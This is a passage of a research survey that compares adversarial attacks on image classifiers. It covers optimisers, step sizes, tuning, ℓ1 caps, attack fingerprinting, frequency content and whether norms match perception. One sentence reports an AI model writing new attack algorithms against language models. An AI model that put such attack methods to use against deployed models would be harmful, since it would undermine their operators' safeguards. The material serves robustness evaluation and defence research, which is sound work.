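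Recombined parts may also be badly tuned. Sheatsley and colleagues use a single value of c for every dataset, norm and optimiser, and they don't describe tuning the step size separately for each combination. An option can therefore do worse because its settings don't suit it.

If every attack uses the same step size α, that could also favour some options. An ℓ2 step has an ℓ2 length of α, but an ℓ∞ step on an MNIST image can have an ℓ2 length of up to 28α, because it can change all 784 pixels by α. This may account for some of the success of ℓ∞ steps, which did best even in tests where the cost used the ℓ2 norm.

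### The disagreement about Adam

Cinà and colleagues looked for features shared by the leading attacks in AttackBench. Nearly all of these attacks normalise the gradient, so that the step size does not depend on the gradient's magnitude. The top attack under each norm also changes its step size during the run, usually by shrinking it. Only a few of the leading attacks use Adam or momentum.

The two studies do not conflict on normalisation. All 576 attacks of Sheatsley and colleagues include a norm layer that normalises the direction, so their tests never compare attacks with and without normalisation. The studies do disagree about Adam. Neither tested the possible reasons for this, so the explanations below are inferred from the designs of the two studies.

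Adam may have won because it shrinks steps automatically. It divides a running average of each pixel's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. If the gradient's sign keeps alternating, the average stays near zero, and with Adam's usual settings the step falls to about a twentieth of its full size. This would damp the jumps that PGD's fixed steps made in the curved two-pixel example. The leaders in AttackBench already shrink their steps on a schedule, so Adam would help them less.

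Adam may also have benefited from longer steps. Its first step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. With an ℓ2 direction on MNIST, that step can be up to 28 times as long as a plain one with the same α. Adam would then look better wherever the plain steps were too short.

The models differ too. Adam's wins came on models without adversarial training, while seven of the nine models in AttackBench have some defence. On the adversarially trained version of the malware dataset, Adam beat plain steps in only 46% of pairs. The overall 50% is also rounded, so Adam could have lost all three of its tests on CIFAR-10, the only dataset the two studies share.

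The two studies also measure attacks differently. Most of the cost settings of Sheatsley and colleagues include time, whereas AttackBench limits queries and scores only the perturbation. This could matter for APGD's optimiser, which is designed for a fixed perturbation budget. AttackBench gives it one in every run, but Sheatsley and colleagues use the envelope to judge it over the whole range of costs, which may explain why it lost to plain steps.

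Carlini–Wagner, the best-known attack that uses Adam, may rank poorly in AttackBench because of its search for c rather than its optimiser. The default search is far too long for the benchmark's query limit, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten it.

Listing the features that leading attacks share is also weaker evidence of why they succeed than swapping components in a controlled experiment. For example, ART's version of APGD normalises the gradient and adapts its step size like the original, but it came last under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10.

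### Searching for the best combination automatically

*HO-FMN* comes closer to a fair test of the optimisers because it tunes each combination before comparing them. It starts from the minimum-norm attack FMN and makes three parts exchangeable:

- the loss: cross-entropy, the difference of logits or DLR
- the optimiser: plain gradient descent, Adam or AdaMax, a relative of Adam
- the step schedule: for gradient descent, either a cosine curve or a cut whenever progress stalls

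This gives 12 configurations. For each one, the method tries 32 settings of hyperparameters such as the step size and momentum to find the one that gives the smallest median ℓ∞ perturbation. It picks the first eight almost at random, then fits a statistical model to the results and uses it to choose the rest.

Of the nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models tested, gradient descent gave the smallest median on seven, six of them with the cosine schedule, and Adam on the other two. But the best result from Adam or AdaMax was always within 2% of the best from gradient descent. Once each optimiser had suitable settings, the choice between them hardly mattered on these models, which suggests that tuning contributed to the large differences in the earlier tests.

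The results were less consistent on three ImageNet models. Gradient descent did best on two, by about 1% and 6%, but on the third its best median perturbation was 26% larger than AdaMax's.

In *HO-FMN*, DLR was part of the best configuration on all nine CIFAR-10 models, which contradicts Sheatsley and colleagues' finding that cross-entropy is far better on adversarially trained models. Tuning may be one reason for the difference. Another may be that Sheatsley and colleagues gave their model only three epochs (passes through the training images) of adversarial training, whereas *HO-FMN* used models from the RobustBench leaderboard.

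Tuning made FMN stronger. At 8/255, the best of the three configurations that tuning ranked highest reduced accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points more than FMN's default settings did. This best configuration also beat the better of two APGD versions on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, by at most 1.4 points. This comparison favors tuned FMN because the best of the three was chosen on the test images. The configuration that tuning ranked first beat APGD on four models, tied on one and lost on four.

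The search also takes time. One FMN run on a batch of 128 images took about 7.5 seconds, while tuning one configuration took 263 seconds. At that rate, tuning all 12 configurations takes almost an hour per model. The best settings can differ between models, so an evaluator has to repeat the search for each one.

Adaptive AutoAttack, a 2021 system by Yao, Bielik and colleagues, searches more widely. Sheatsley and colleagues describe it as greedily choosing a basic attack, such as FGSM, PGD or Carlini–Wagner, and pairing it with a loss and extra routines such as a random start. *HO-FMN* criticises it for wasting trials on poor candidates and for not tuning the attacks' own settings.

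Changing only the optimiser can make a large difference to the success of a black-box attack. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares general-purpose search algorithms, several from the same evolutionary family as the one-pixel attack's optimiser. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 0.1, success rates ranged from 24.7% with an algorithm called INFO to 48.1% with JADE, a version of differential evolution that adapts its own settings. No algorithm succeeded with a limit of 0.01.

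The percentages fit a sample of 77 images, so INFO fooled 19 and JADE 37. That gap is too large to be mostly chance, but JADE's lead over the related SHADE, which fooled 30, could be mostly chance. INFO behaves like a greedy local search and soon stops improving, while JADE uses more queries to find stronger perturbations, so a tight query limit could narrow the gap between INFO and JADE.

All these searches choose from a list of parts that people wrote. In *Claudini* (2026), the AI model Claude instead wrote new attack algorithms, but these attacked language models, where the attacker chooses text rather than pixel values. By its sixth experiment, Claude had beaten the best result from automatic tuning of 25 existing methods, and its 82nd version reached a loss ten times lower.

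## How the perturbations differ

Two attacks can fool the same model on the same image but change the image in very different ways. One cause is the norm in the distance constraint, which determines which changes count as small. Another is the algorithm, because two algorithms can reach different solutions to the same problem.

The two-pixel classifier isolates the effect of the norm because the exact smallest perturbation is known for each norm. The table lists these perturbations, which lower the score g = 4x₁ − 3x₂ from 0.5 to 0.

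| Norm minimised | Perturbation | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | Peak change (ℓ∞) | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (−0.125, 0) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.08, 0.06) | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.96 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.071, 0.071) | 0.143 | 0.101 | 0.071 | 2 |

Effective support, ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², estimates how many values the perturbation substantially changes. If k values change by the same amount and the rest stay fixed, it equals k. Unlike ℓ0, it barely counts changes that are much smaller than the others. The perturbation (−0.125, 0.001) has an ℓ0 size of 2 but an effective support of only 1.02.

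### How concentrated an ℓ1 attack has to be

ℓ1 attacks tend to spend their budget on a few values, because the steepest ℓ1 step changes only the value with the largest gradient. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether the attacks depend on this. They kept the ℓ1 budget B and added a cap c on the change to any single value, which gives the admissible set

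S(B, c; x) = {δ : ‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c, and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1}.

Setting c = 1 removes the cap, since no pixel value can change by more than 1 anyway.

For the two-pixel classifier with B = 0.14, the best perturbation without a cap is (−0.14, 0), which lowers the score to −0.06. With a cap of 0.1, the best perturbation is (−0.1, 0.04), which lowers the score to −0.02 and still succeeds. The cap weakens the attack only slightly here because the second pixel's gradient is nearly as steep as the first's.

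Shirian and colleagues used the ℓ1 versions of APGD and FMN, along with SLIDE, a relative of PGD that follows only the largest 1% of gradient entries at each step. They attacked six classifiers that had not been adversarially trained, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and ImageNet. Pairing each attack with each classifier gave 18 settings. The main budgets were 4 for the CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and the caps ranged from 64/255 down to 2/255. For each setting, they chose the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

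The selected cap was at most 32/255, with a median of 8/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the peak change fell by a median of 80% and effective support nearly tripled. The selection rule already required attacks to keep 95% of their success, so the tightness of the caps matters more than the 97%. Against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, for example, APGD succeeded on 89% of images without a cap and 85% with a cap of 4/255.

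The capped perturbations are still sparse. An ℓ1 budget of 20 allows changes of 4/255 to only 1,275 values, less than 1% of the 150,528 in an ImageNet photograph. The budget itself prevents an attack from changing the whole image by a visible amount.

#### Two controls

A capped attack might have a lower peak only because it uses less of its budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues measured the ℓ1 size of each successful capped perturbation and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that size as its budget. The table gives the medians.

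| Attack and images | Peak, uncapped | Peak, capped | Effective support, uncapped | Effective support, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, CIFAR-10 | 0.306 | 0.063 | 37 | 90 |
| APGD, ImageNet | 0.457 | 0.016 | 215 | 1,770 |
| SLIDE, CIFAR-10 | 0.285 | 0.126 | 38 | 55 |
| SLIDE, ImageNet | 0.154 | 0.031 | 502 | 981 |

The uncapped attacks succeeded on 97% to almost 100% of these images, so nearly all of the images have both concentrated and spread-out adversarial perturbations of the same ℓ1 size. The algorithm determines which kind the attack returns.

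The other control applied the cap only after the attack had finished, by clipping every change that exceeded it. With a cap of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, clipped APGD perturbations succeeded on 47% of images, compared with 92% when the cap applied throughout the attack. For FMN, the rates were 4% and 92%.

In the two-pixel example, clipping (−0.14, 0) to a cap of 0.1 leaves (−0.1, 0), where the score is 0.1 and the attack fails. Clipping removes 0.04 of the budget that could have brightened the second pixel. When the attack applies the cap after every step, later steps can use that budget on other pixels. FMN probably loses more than APGD because it stops close to the boundary, where almost any clipping makes the attack fail.

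The extreme sparsity of ordinary ℓ1 perturbations thus comes partly from the optimiser, and the attacks can succeed without being so sparse. Concentrating the budget gives the largest fall in a linear score, but an attack with more budget than it needs can succeed with a smaller fall. Consistent with this, when Shirian and colleagues doubled the ℓ1 budget, the selected cap became tighter in 10 of the 18 settings and stayed the same in the other eight.

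#### Why a tighter cap sometimes helped

Against a vision transformer on ImageNet, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped run must have missed some adversarial examples. The cap changes the path the optimiser takes, which sometimes helps it find them.

More searching should then narrow the gap, as it did in a test on 700 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. One run of APGD succeeded on 88.7% of images without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 64/255. The best of five runs succeeded on 92.4% and 94.4%, narrowing the gap from 4 points to 2. The remaining gap may partly reflect how Shirian and colleagues chose the best run. They kept the one with the highest cross-entropy, which doesn't always produce a misclassified image.

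Comparing against a weak uncapped run also understates how much the cap lowers the success rate. At the cap selected for the vision transformer, 4/255, APGD succeeded on 67.25% of images. That is 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of APGD's best rate at any cap.

#### Adversarially trained models

The results were much less uniform on four adversarially trained models. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ1 attacks, APGD kept 97% of its success at 32/255. On two models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, APGD fell below the 95% threshold at every cap tested. SLIDE kept its success on the same two models at 64/255 and 4/255.

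Shirian and colleagues don't give a cause, but two seem plausible from their numbers. Attacks on robust models have little budget to spare, so they may need to distribute it as efficiently as possible. Training against ℓ∞ attacks also prepares a model for small changes to many values, so its main weakness may be large changes to a few values.

SLIDE's tolerance of the 4/255 cap on the ImageNet model probably reflects the weakness of the attack more than any property of the model. Without a cap, SLIDE fooled only 44 of 731 images, compared with about 152 for APGD. Keeping 95% of those 44 meant losing no more than two images.

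### Trying to group attacks by their perturbations

If a group of attacks produced similar perturbations, an evaluator could test a defence against one of them and skip the rest. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024), in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, looked for such groups among twelve attacks, including FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool, JSMA, ZOO and HopSkipJump. They ran each attack with many settings against two CIFAR-10 classifiers, using 100 images.

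Each perturbation was described by twelve measures. Four were the usual norms, which ignore where in the image a change occurs, so shuffling the entries of δ can turn a smooth patch into scattered noise without changing them. The other eight came from research on image quality and include measures of blockiness, colour distortion and loss of visual information.

To count as a group, attacks had to pass three tests:

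- A clustering algorithm puts their perturbations together.
- A model that learns to predict one attack's success from the twelve measures can also predict the other's.
- The same holds for predicting whether two detectors, MagNet and Feature Squeezing, flag the altered image.

Only HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, another label-only attack, formed a group on both classifiers. FGSM and BIM formed a weaker group. Most other similarities disappeared when the classifier changed. DeepFool and ZOO, for example, clustered together on only one classifier. A predictor trained on BIM predicted the detection of FGSM images fairly well on ResNet-50, with a correlation of 0.60, but only 0.12 on the other network. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that leaving out any attack can compromise the evaluation of a defence.

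The choice of settings probably contributed to the failure. The listed budgets run from 0.001 to 0.01 for FGSM and from 0.01 to 10 for PGD, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white. PGD succeeded every time and the detectors caught nearly all its images, so a predictor had almost no variation to learn from. Some measures also overlap. Mean squared error, for instance, is the squared ℓ2 norm divided by the number of values, so it adds no information beyond ℓ2. The study is good evidence that these twelve measures don't sort attacks reliably, but it can't show that the perturbations have no recognisable pattern.

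### Recognising the attack

A neural network given the whole perturbation can usually identify the attack that produced it. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, trained one to distinguish five attacks from each other and from unaltered images. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, used 17 classes, most of them combinations of an attack and a budget. Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *PRAT*, used 13 attacks, some of them plain noise or blur.

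A defender normally has only the altered image, so all three groups also estimated the perturbation from it. Nicholson and Emanuele use the simplest method. They compress the altered image as a JPEG, which removes much of the perturbation, and subtract the compressed version from the altered image.

| Study | True perturbation | Estimated perturbation | Altered image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 94% | 94% | 58% |
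| Souri and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 96% | 86% | 59% |
| Nicholson and Emanuele | 99% | 85% | 55% |
| Ambati and colleagues | not tested | 80% | 73% |

Souri and colleagues, and Ambati and colleagues, gave their networks the altered image along with the perturbation or its estimate.

Nicholson and Emanuele also plotted two image-quality measures for every altered image and found that the images did not cluster by attack. This is consistent with the failed grouping and helps explain it, because reducing an image to a few numbers discards the pattern the network recognises.

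Much of that pattern follows from the algorithms. FGSM changes nearly every value by exactly ε, and Square Attack leaves stripes and squares. Under ℓ∞, the largest change in the true perturbation also usually reveals the budget, so some of the 17 classes are easy to separate.

An attack is harder to identify when its perturbations are small. Ambati and colleagues' network recognised FGSM in 75% of cases at a budget of 2 brightness levels and 95% at 16. It most often confused DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and NewtonFool, which all make small perturbations fitted to the individual image. Confusion between DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner is expected, because both seek the smallest ℓ2 perturbation. If there were only one such perturbation and both found it, their results would be identical, as they are on the two-pixel classifier, so a network can distinguish them only by how their results deviate from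 the minimum.

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports 97% accuracy in identifying which attack altered network-traffic data. Its method recognised DeepFool, FGSM, PGD and ZOO almost perfectly, but was less accurate on HopSkipJump, JSMA and two versions of Carlini–Wagner. DeepFool is therefore easy to recognise on at least some non-image data.

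That classifier chose only among attacks it had seen in training. When Ambati and colleagues tested theirs on unfamiliar attacks, it picked the correct broad family from three options only 57% of the time. *SHERLOC* (2026) notes that most methods for inferring the attack are tailored to particular families and make strong assumptions about the attacker's optimiser.

Related attacks share some traits. A detector in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), trained only on FGSM images, separated altered images from clean ones with 99.8% average accuracy on other gradient attacks, such as BIM and PGD.

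#### Noise and edges

In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) found that perturbations from fixed-budget attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD and AutoAttack) look like noise, while those from minimum-norm attacks (Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool) follow the edges of objects in the image. They confirmed this on 200 images by measuring how strongly edges in the perturbation correlate with edges in the photograph.

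Their detector, which looks for signs of noise, worked much better on the noise-like attacks. On one vision transformer, it scored 99% for FGSM and 98% for PGD, but 77% for Carlini–Wagner and 79% for DeepFool, where 50% is chance. The shape of the perturbations may not be the only reason, because their size also differed. The noise-like attacks had a budget of 8/255, while Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool minimize their perturbations, and smaller perturbations are harder to detect.

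The perturbation also depends on the model being attacked. Krakover and colleagues show that FGSM produces visibly different patterns on a vision transformer and a convolutional network, even with the same norm and budget.

### Fine and smooth perturbations

A perturbation can also be described by its spatial frequencies. Changes that alternate from one pixel to the next have a high frequency, and gradual shading has a low one. In the two-pixel example, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation, (−0.08, 0.06), is the sum of a smooth part, (−0.01, −0.01), and an alternating part, (−0.07, 0.07). The alternating part has 98% of the energy (the sum of the squared changes).

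FGSM and PGD also produce mostly fine patterns, but to different degrees. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) compares the two attacks on a single photograph of peppers, with a budget of 16/255 for each. FGSM raised a measure of pixel-to-pixel variation to between 4.1 and 5.0 times the clean image's value, while PGD raised it to about twice the clean image's value. One photograph illustrates the difference but doesn't establish how common it is.

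Changing how a transfer attack searches can make its perturbations smoother. *TESSER* (2025) adds a smoothness penalty, which lowers the share of high-frequency energy from about 52–55% to 45–47%. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes the compressed code from which an image generator rebuilds the picture, instead of changing pixels directly. Its perturbations are concentrated at low frequencies because the generator turns changes in the code into smooth changes in the image.

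An attack needs neither high frequencies nor extreme sparsity to succeed. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested PGD on 400 samples at a budget of 8/255, and the attack succeeded on 79% when restricted to low frequencies and 82% when restricted to high ones. The targets were vision-language models, which take both images and text, so the figures may differ for ordinary classifiers.

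Changing the norm can also change the frequencies. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, replace the usual distance constraint with

δᵀMδ ≤ ε²,

where the matrix M sets the cost of each pattern of change. They build M from Gabor patterns, which are small striped patches of various widths and directions. The best step is then M⁻¹v, rescaled to the budget, where v is the gradient. If M is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary ℓ2 step.

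Suppose the model in the two-pixel example stays the same, but M changes how we measure the size of a perturbation, so that the energy of the alternating part counts four times as much. The smallest successful perturbation becomes about (−0.104, 0.028), and the alternating share of its energy falls from 98% to 75%.

Kouni and colleagues report that their attack succeeds more often and transfers better than pixel-based and frequency-based alternatives. However, they had to convert the budget from one norm to the other, so the size of the advantage depends partly on the conversion factor.

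### Whether norms track what people see

Shirian and colleagues cite two objections to ℓp norms from 2018. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter argued that images close together in an ℓp norm need not look alike, and Gilmer and colleagues questioned such norms as a model of security. Norms can overstate or understate how visible a change is. If an image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes shifts sideways by one pixel, every value changes by the maximum amount, yet a viewer sees the same stripes. Conversely, an ℓ1 budget that would be invisible when spread over a photograph can turn one black pixel white.

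Shirian and colleagues compared capped and uncapped attacks using LPIPS and DISTS, two learned measures of how different two images look. On ImageNet, capping APGD at 4/255 lowered the median LPIPS distance by 68% and the median DISTS distance by 62% under the same ℓ1 budget. The reductions were 38% and 33% for FMN, and 26% and 18% for SLIDE. Perturbations of equal ℓ1 size can therefore differ greatly on a measure designed to imitate perception.

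Peak change doesn't solve the problem either, since its rank correlation across these perturbations was only 0.34 with LPIPS and 0.42 with DISTS. Effective support did worse. Shirian and colleagues also say that LPIPS and DISTS can't establish what people would notice. Establishing that would take an experiment with human viewers, which they didn't run.

The usual argument for norms is that they make results reproducible. Anyone can compute the ℓ∞ size of a perturbation and get the same number, so two attacks with the same budget face the same limit. This is a good reason to use norms to rank attacks, since a ranking only requires that every attack solve the same problem. It is a much weaker reason to treat a success rate as the risk from changes people can't see, because the budget excludes some invisible changes, such as the shifted stripes, and can allow visible ones.
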